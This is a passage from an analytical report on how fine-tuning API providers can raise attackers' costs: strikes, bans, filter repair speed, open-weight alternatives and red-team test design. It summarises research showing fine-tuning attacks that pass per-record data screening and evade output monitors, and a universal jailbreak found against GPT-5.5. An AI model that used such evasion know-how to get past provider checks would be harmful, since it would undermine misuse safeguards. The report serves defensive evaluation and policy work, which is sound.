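A provider can learn from rejected jobs only when an attacker submits jobs that it rejects. Strikes, job limits and delayed verdicts have a similar weakness, because they work by making each failure a bigger setback. They have little effect on an attacker whose first job passes or who copies a method that someone else found, and none on an attacker who trains an open-weight model privately.

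### When no single record looks harmful

A pointwise check judges one item at a time, such as one record in a training file or one conversation with the finished model. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that pointwise checks can't stop every fine-tuning attack, however accurate they become. The paper treats OpenAI's data screening as pointwise because it rejects a file for containing too many individual violations.

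If every record in an attacker's file could just as easily have come from an honest customer, a check that evaluates each record on its own can't reject the attacker's records without also rejecting the same records from honest customers. The harm comes from the way the records combine, which the check never examines.

Counting the flagged records doesn't distinguish the attacker's file from a similar honest one. If the check flags a share q of honest records of this kind, it flags the same share of the attacker's, so either file will have about n × q flagged records out of n. In this idealized case, the attacker's failure rate equals the false positive rate for similar honest files. If that rate is 1%, the attacker needs 1/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.01 attempts on average, compared with 20 at the 95% failure rate used earlier.

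Davies and colleagues compare this to a programmer who adds many flaws to a large program. Each looks minor, but together they let an intruder in. A reviewer can find the problem only by looking at many changes at once, which takes a lot of work and tends to cause false alarms.

The argument assumes that providers allow some requests containing harmful text, because honest customers may need to translate or classify it, and that a model has several ordinary ways of answering the same question. Both assumptions seem realistic. A provider could ban harmful text from training files, but then a company couldn't train a model to moderate its own forum. The ban also might not be enough. When Davies and colleagues removed all harmful text from the training data, their models still answered between 69% and 98% of the harmful test questions correctly.

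In the main tests, Davies and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. The training files passed OpenAI's screening, and the resulting models correctly answered at least 98% of multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright theft. The researchers then added two monitors to check each conversation with the finished model for policy violations or anything suspicious. With both monitors running, the models still gave correct answers undetected on 82% to 100% of the questions. Two older attacks, which disguise text in ways that look strange, did so on only 16% to 34%. The researchers also had to leave out some of the training data for one of the older attacks because OpenAI's screening had flagged it.

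The new attacks were also cheap. Each file had about a thousand records, and training on one would cost at most $75 at GPT-4.1's current price if no record is longer than 1,000 tokens. An attacker with a working file needs only one job, so a limit on the number of jobs would not stop them.

Each answer is a choice among four options, so the attacker learns at most two bits per request. A page of written instructions probably contains a few thousand bits, so extracting one this way could take more than a thousand requests. Davies and colleagues outline a way to get longer answers but didn't test it, and they don't consider their attack the most practical one available.

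### Defences the argument doesn't cover

The argument applies only to checks that judge each item alone, not to a provider that compares records within a file or, as in batch-level monitoring, across jobs. However, Davies and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could learn from a file in which the telltale pattern was spread more thinly, with little loss of accuracy. That should make the pattern harder to spot in a sample of records, but they didn't test a detector on it.

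Post-training evaluation isn't covered either, though it may still miss the attack if the model gives harmful information only when the attacker asks in a particular way.

Davies and colleagues list several other defences that somebody should test against their attack:

- training the original model so that its safeguards are harder to remove
- mixing harmless data into the customer's training run
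- reading the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful exchange
- asking the fine-tuned model itself whether a request is harmful

The argument also doesn't apply to the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built, because the agent can take in the whole file. To make sure no line is missed, other models summarize the file in chunks, and another model combines the summaries. An attack could still get past the agent, because summaries leave out detail and a faint pattern across thousands of ordinary records could disappear at either step.

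Identity checks can't make a harmless-looking file fail, but they tell the provider whom to ban if it later discovers the misuse.

### Copying a method that works

An attacker can also avoid repeated attempts by using a method that someone else has already found. Let C be the cost of finding it, r the cost of using it once, and N the number of attackers who use it. If they share the cost of discovery equally, each pays

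C / N + r

The attacker with 1,000 unrelated ideas has, on average, 499 jobs rejected before one passes. If each file takes $20 of labour and the provider waives the training fees, those rejections cost $9,980. With seven strikes per account and $200 of required spending on each, the attacker also uses up 71 accounts, which cost $14,200. The search therefore costs $24,180. Using the method once costs $345, which covers a $125 training fee, $200 for one account and $20 for half an hour of labour.

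A lone attacker pays $24,525 in total. Ten attackers who share the method pay $2,763 each, 100 pay $587, and 1,000 pay $369. Sharing therefore removes most of the effect of strikes and quotas. If the provider made every rejection cost $20 more, the lone attacker would pay another $9,980, but each attacker in the group of 100 would pay only about $100 more.

There seem to be no public figures on how often attackers share methods for getting training files past a filter, so these numbers are only illustrative. Criminals certainly share such costs elsewhere, as the customers of malware-scanning services and Claude resellers did. But as more people use a method, the provider receives more similar files and is likely to notice them sooner. A skilled attacker with a valuable use for the model may therefore prefer to keep the method secret.

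### Why the speed of repair matters

The number of attackers who can share a method depends on how long it keeps working. Suppose two new attackers start using it each day until the provider repairs the filter and withdraws all their models. After T days, the number of attackers, N, is 1 + 2T. The discoverer has used the method for T days, and the 2T later attackers have used it for half that time on average, so their combined use is T + T² days.

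| Time until repair | Attackers | Cost per attacker | Total days of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15 | $1,957 | 56 |
| 30 days | 61 | $741 | 930 |
| 90 days | 181 | $479 | 8,190 |

If the provider takes 90 days instead of 30 to repair the filter, the cost per attacker falls by about a third, but total use of the method increases almost ninefold. A quick repair also makes the method harder to sell. If the filter stays broken for only a week, the discoverer has to recover $24,180 from 14 buyers, or about $1,700 each, compared with $134 each from 180 buyers over 90 days.

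Harmful models that have already passed the filter will keep working after the provider fixes it, so the provider also has to find them. To do that, it needs the old training files or at least fingerprints of them. If it can't tell which models are harmful, it could retire the base model and every fine-tuned version of it, but that would hurt honest customers. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, although it says it may move faster for safety reasons.

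Hosted services do have an advantage in making repairs, because the provider can change the filter for every new job without showing anyone outside what changed. A company that makes software for other people's computers has to send each user an update, and attackers can study the fix before users install it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes an example on its page *Open-weight models*. In an October 2026 test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 took Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

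A fix by one provider doesn't protect the others. In 2025, OpenAI paid a $2,000 bounty for an attack on fine-tuning services that Anthropic also acknowledged as a vulnerability. Bounties can speed up fixes by giving people who find a weakness a reason to report it. But selling an attack to 100 buyers at $250 each would earn $25,000, so bounties work best with researchers who would rather not sell to criminals.

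### Training an open-weight model

The option of training an open-weight model privately limits what a rational attacker will spend on a hosted service. Let V_hosted be the value to the attacker of a fine-tuned hosted model, V_open the value of a fine-tuned open one, and K the cost of training and running the open one. The hosted service is the better choice only if the attacker spends less on it than

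V_hosted − V_open + K

This spending includes fees, accounts, labour and the cost of waiting. If the open model costs $500 to train and run and is just as useful, the attacker will spend at most $500 on the hosted service. The $24,525 search makes sense only if the hosted model is worth at least $24,025 more than the open one. An attacker who shares a method with 99 others pays $587, so the hosted model needs to be worth only $87 more.

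Once attacking the service costs more than this limit, raising the cost further does not affect attackers who compare prices, because they have already left. The provider has protected its own service, but the attacker can still do most of the harm if the open model is nearly as good.

Some attackers may not need to fine-tune open models to remove refusals, because the models' safeguards hardly interfered with tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) also points out that a developer can't withdraw an open model or repair its safeguards once people have downloaded it. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one run of a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is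 also open. These figures exclude training, which could cost considerably more than $500 for a large model.

### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 estimate put the gap at around three months.

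But an attacker can't fine-tune every closed model. The following scores compare some of the models that Microsoft offered for fine-tuning in May 2026 with an open model and a newer closed one:

| Model | Who can fine-tune it | Index score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Azure customers | 137.6 | 135.1 to 142.9 |
| o4-mini | Azure customers, by reinforcement only | 146.9 | 143.7 to 153.6 |
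| GPT-5 | Approved Azure customers, by reinforcement only | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Anyone who can run it | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not on Microsoft's list | 158.2 | 155.4 to 165.8 |

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 as an open model in April 2026. Its lead over GPT-4.1 exceeds the margin of error, though its lead over GPT-5 is well within it. DeepSeek's open R1 model had probably overtaken GPT-4.1 by the end of May 2025, about six weeks after GPT-4.1 came out. An attacker who wants general ability therefore has little reason to try to get past Azure's filter, and the four-month gap doesn't apply to the models they could train there. That gap would apply to a service that let customers train its newest model, and other providers may offer stronger models than Microsoft does. The hosted model may also be better at a particular task despite a lower overall score.

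### Which attackers does the gap matter to?

Someone who wants fluent scam messages or political propaganda probably doesn't need the best model, so a lead of a few months over open models hardly matters to them. It matters much more to an attacker whose task is just beyond what open models can do.

The gap between open and closed models is best studied in hacking. On short hacking tasks, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for much of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six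 to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. A well-funded group that wants to break into a target before its defenders catch up might pay a lot to fine-tune a closed model with that lead, if a provider allowed it.

Attackers with little equipment face a larger gap between the models they can run and the best models, because the best open models need far more memory than a home computer has. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. An attacker who can't afford to rent larger machines may therefore value a hosted service more than a well-equipped group does, but also has less money to spend on getting past its filter.

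The gap also limits how long it is worth searching for attackers who want a particular level of ability. If an open model will match the hosted one in four months and each verdict takes a week, the attacker has time for about 17 rounds. The earlier search through 20 families of ideas takes about 35 rounds on average when the attacker tries one idea at a time, so the open model would usually be available first.

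## How can a provider find out whether repeated attempts pay?

An attacker's costs depend on numbers that providers don't publish and may not know, such as how many jobs an attacker must submit before one is accepted. A provider can measure these numbers by paying a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and recording what each success costs.

Suppose 2% of an attacker's jobs get through. A job costs $2, an account costs $20, and the provider bans an account after three rejections. The attacker needs 50 jobs on average to get one through, which cost $100. Each of the 49 rejections uses up a third of an account, which adds about $327, so the total is about $427. This invented example shows how a badly designed test can mislead.

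### Testing under ordinary conditions

To measure the full $427, testers have to work under the same conditions as an attacker. They should sign up like anyone else, wait in the same queues, work within the same quotas, see the same rejection messages and lose the account after enough strikes. The provider's support and enforcement staff shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers, because they may treat those accounts differently.

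*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research group GovAI, finds that evaluations mostly cover the safeguards in the model itself and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, because the safeguards can differ between platforms. The US digital rights group CDT (2024) asked the government to encourage tests in realistic deployment environments.

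Outside researchers have a reason to avoid ordinary accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that some fear account suspensions or legal action for testing in good faith. A provider could promise not to sue approved testers or restrict their personal accounts, but still ban the accounts they use for the test.

The test also has to cover the version that customers will use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document it published with the model, describes AISI's test of the model's safeguards against hacking. In six hours of expert work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak, which got the model to answer every malicious request in the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

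### How exempt accounts make an attack look cheap

In the $427 example, testers whose accounts are exempt from bans would report a cost of $100. They would report the same amount if the provider banned accounts after a single strike, although a real attacker would then pay $1,080, so the provider couldn't use their results to choose between the two policies.

AISI's $330 attack on a prompt filter has this problem too. If the filter had flagged 1% of the 660,000 queries and the attacker had lost an account for every three flags, the attack would have used up 2,200 accounts. Those would have cost $572 at 26 cents each, more than the queries themselves, or $44,000 at $20 each.

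Inside information also makes an attack cheaper. For its tests of GPT-5, AISI received prototype safeguards, the design of the monitoring system and the monitors' written reasoning. It found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI says that an ordinary user developing that jailbreak would have triggered numerous flags and eventually a ban. It doesn't say how many flags, so outsiders can't work out how much bans would have added to the cost of the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both the total number of queries and the number flagged, so that readers can calculate the cost using their own prices for each.

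Eykholt and colleagues criticise similar assumptions in a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker hides one improper request among many others. This worked every time when the attacker knew the complete access log, but only 25% of the time when the attacker knew part of it. Even that part contained about 24,700 requests for a single week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140.

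Tests with special access are still a good way to find weaknesses quickly, but they can't show what the same attack would cost a customer.

### How a short test makes an attack look expensive

If the true success rate is 2%, a team that submits 20 jobs has a 67% chance of getting none through. It might conclude that the filter works, even though a third of attackers who made 20 attempts would succeed.

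A single success isn't much more informative. If one of 50 jobs passes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.05% to 10.7%, so the expected cost of an attack could be anywhere from $75 to $17,000. With ten passes in 500 jobs, the cost range narrows to about $230 to $900. At the prices in the example, those 500 jobs would cost the provider roughly $4,300 in fees and accounts, plus labour.

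A small team may also lack the one person who would have found the weakness. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 without finding a jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced good answers. AISI, which had inside information, did find a jailbreak that evaded them all. After a release, far more people can try, and they can share what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions an alleged jailbreak for hacking that led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

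Testers can make short and long tests comparable by reporting the success rate for each number of attempts, as *Fair ASR* (2026) does for jailbreaks. If each job has a 2% chance of success, 18% of attackers would succeed within ten jobs, 64% within 50 and 95% within 150. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures the time to the first success, with the statistical methods medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. These methods treat a tester who stops after 30 rejected jobs as someone who hasn't succeeded yet, rather than as someone who never would.

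### What to record

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Jobs submitted | The success rate and the fees |
| Jobs rejected, and at which stage | The number of strikes, and how long each verdict took |
| Accounts lost, and what it took to replace each one | The real price of a ban |
| Days elapsed and hours worked | The cost of waiting and the cost of labour, separately |
| Money spent, including on other models | The cost of rehearsals that the provider can't see |
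| Each tester's skill and experience | Which attackers the results apply to |
| The reason for each change to a file | Whether success came from feedback or from prior knowledge |

The provider has to define success before the test starts. For GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with biology PhDs, who reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours, or one every eight hours. Only three of the reports contained specific information that OpenAI considered useful for making a biological weapon, or one every 127 hours. OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked those three as well, so by the strictest definition nobody succeeded. In a fine-tuning test, a job that passes should count as a success only if the resulting model is useful for the attacker's task.

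The 19 testers also shared their discoveries in a Slack channel, so the average of eight hours doesn't show how long one person working alone would take. To measure that, a provider has to keep its testers from sharing what they find.

Counting planning time can change the result considerably. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes a test of whether intruders could identify people in anonymised search data. The testers made 93 identifications in 283 hours, or one every three hours. Without the 98 hours of strategy and planning, it was one every two hours. The three-hour figure is a better guide to how long the first attacker needs, and the two-hour figure to how long someone needs when copying a known method.

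Some measures of an attacker's effort leave out part of it. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) discounts a jailbreak's success according to the number of queries it needed, but leaves out computing that doesn't involve the target model. In a fine-tuning test, that would exclude all rehearsals on open-weight models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's testers had to get detailed answers to eight harmful requests. The paper's query total includes only users whom the filter refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who had joined for other reasons. The same rule would exclude a careful attacker who was rarely refused.

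### Did the rejection message help?

Testers can record why they changed each file, but they may not know whether the rejection message helped. Using feedback also doesn't guarantee success. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of automated testing tools, describes one that used an application's diagnostic messages to refine its request but never obtained the password-like secret it was trying to get. Another tool responded to a rejection by claiming to have authorization, and the application accepted the claim.

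A control group would give a clearer answer. The provider could assign testers at random to three groups:

- The first sees the full rejection message.
- The second sees only whether each job passed.
- The third has to prepare all its files in advance and sees no verdicts until the end.

Comparing the first two groups would show how much the reasons help an attacker, and comparing the second and third would show how much the verdicts alone help. Any success in the third group must come from prior knowledge or luck.

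Suppose giving reasons for rejections cuts the average search from 50 jobs to 25. The provider would need about 33 successful searches in each of the first two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The roughly 2,500 jobs involved would cost $21,000 in fees and accounts, plus $50,000 in labour at $20 per file, which a large provider could afford.

There doesn't seem to be a published trial of this kind for fine-tuning, though a provider may have run one privately. Kaneko and Baldwin came close when they varied how much automated attackers could see, but they tested prompts, and the attackers saw more of the model's output rather than reasons for a rejection. *False Floors* (2026) uses an attacker with a fixed prompt template as a control for one that picks the template that worked best in earlier runs. The fixed attacker succeeded 70.3% of the time and the adaptive one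 70.2%, so adapting gained nothing. However, the adaptive attacker had to choose one template for five different models, which is harder than adapting to a single filter.

### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

A provider that knows what an attack costs must still decide whether that cost is high enough. The *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that some developers and outside researchers have begun using safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk.

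The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for reaching such a decision. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, and preferably which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. AISI recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence. It distinguishes safeguards that stop users from getting harmful results from those that keep attackers out. Bans would be in the second group, but AISI's summary of the guidance gives no rule for counting them.

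In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, present a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, red team members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many requests each member fulfils against the time they spend.

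AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that it is often impractical to test all the safeguards at once. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban anyone, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results would be more erratic. Instead, it tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

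This is much better than ignoring bans, since testers still have a reason to avoid them. But immediate notice of a ban gives testers a clearer signal than an attacker would get under delayed enforcement, and they keep their fine-tuned models. A fine-tuning provider could check whether the added time is realistic by actually banning a small group of testers.

The developer then converts time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) the chance of success after t days, and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to continue. The yearly risk is

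a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this once without the assistant and once with the protected assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce the risk by making each attempt take longer. If an attacker makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some will have given up by then.

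For example, suppose an attacker needs answers to 80 requests and makes four requests a day. With an unprotected assistant this takes 20 days, and the attempt then has a 10% chance of success. With a protected assistant, evading the safeguards takes another 40 days. Suppose also that there are 50 attempts a year, and that half of the attackers would continue for 20 days but only a tenth for 60. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 2.5 a year to 0.5. If 0.2 successes a year would happen without any assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.3.

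This result depends heavily on how long a ban delays an attacker. Suppose 20 of the 40 days come from ten bans, at two days each, but an attacker can actually buy a new account in minutes. The attempt then takes 40 days instead of 60. If a fifth of attackers would continue that long, there is one success a year and the assistant adds 0.8, nearly three times the first estimate.

The method needs some changes for fine-tuning. A single job that passes may produce a model that answers every later request, so nearly all the extra time comes before the first answer. The method also counts only time, so a provider would have to convert the money spent on fees and accounts into days. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as having less than $30,000, and $427 is a small expense for most of that range.

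They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and compensate by making choices that tend to overstate the risk. Their testers are more skilled than a typical novice, earn bonuses for success, and learn how each answer scored. These choices make sense for deciding whether a service is safe enough to release. They are less suitable for comparing policies, because testers who always see a score might do equally well whether or not the provider explains its rejections.

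### Comparing policies

A provider can use the $427 example to compare three changes: banning after one strike, halving the attacker's success rate with a better filter, and doubling the fee. The first column of results uses the original assumptions, and each other column changes one of them.

| Policy | Original assumptions | Accounts cost $0.26 | Rejected jobs are free | Chance of success doubles after each rejection |
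|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban after three strikes | $427 | $104 | $329 | $38 |
| Ban after one strike | $1,080 | $113 | $982 | $94 |
| Half the success rate | $860 | $209 | $662 | $46 |
| Double the fee | $527 | $204 | $331 | $49 |

The original assumptions are that each job has the same, independent chance of passing, every rejection counts as a strike, and the provider charges for every job. The costs exclude waiting and labour, and they count each strike as a third of the price of an account. An attacker who has to buy whole accounts would pay $440 instead of $427, but the order of the policies would be the same. These costs are averages. Half of attackers would need no more than 35 jobs, while one in ten would need more than 114.

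Of the three changes, banning after one strike adds the most to the attacker's costs if an account costs more than $6.25, and the least if it costs less than about $3. But the purchase price may understate an account's real cost. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which tests a defence that assumes each attacker keeps one account, notes that switching accounts takes effort and may look suspicious.

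Labour also changes how the measures rank. Halving the success rate means the attacker has to prepare twice as many files. If each file costs $20 to prepare, this raises the attacker's total to $2,860, compared with $2,080 for banning after one strike. If rejected jobs are free, doubling the fee adds only $2.

The last column shows an attacker who learns quickly. Their first job has a 2% chance of passing and the chance doubles with each further job, so they need about five jobs on average. Doubling the fee raises their costs slightly more than halving the initial success rate does, because they can make up for the lower rate with one extra job. Learning cuts their cost from $427 to $38. If withholding the reasons for rejection prevented all learning, it would add $388 to this attacker's costs, while banning after one strike would add $56. An attacker who could still learn something from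 the verdicts alone would pay less than $427, and a trial with a control group could show how much less.

The table doesn't count honest customers. In the earlier base-rate example of 10,000 customers, banning after one strike would remove 100 honest customers, while banning after three would remove 25 if half of their repairs fail each time. The stricter rule would therefore ban 75 more honest customers, and it would add about $6,500 to the combined costs of ten attackers. If accounts cost 26 cents each, it would add only about $85.
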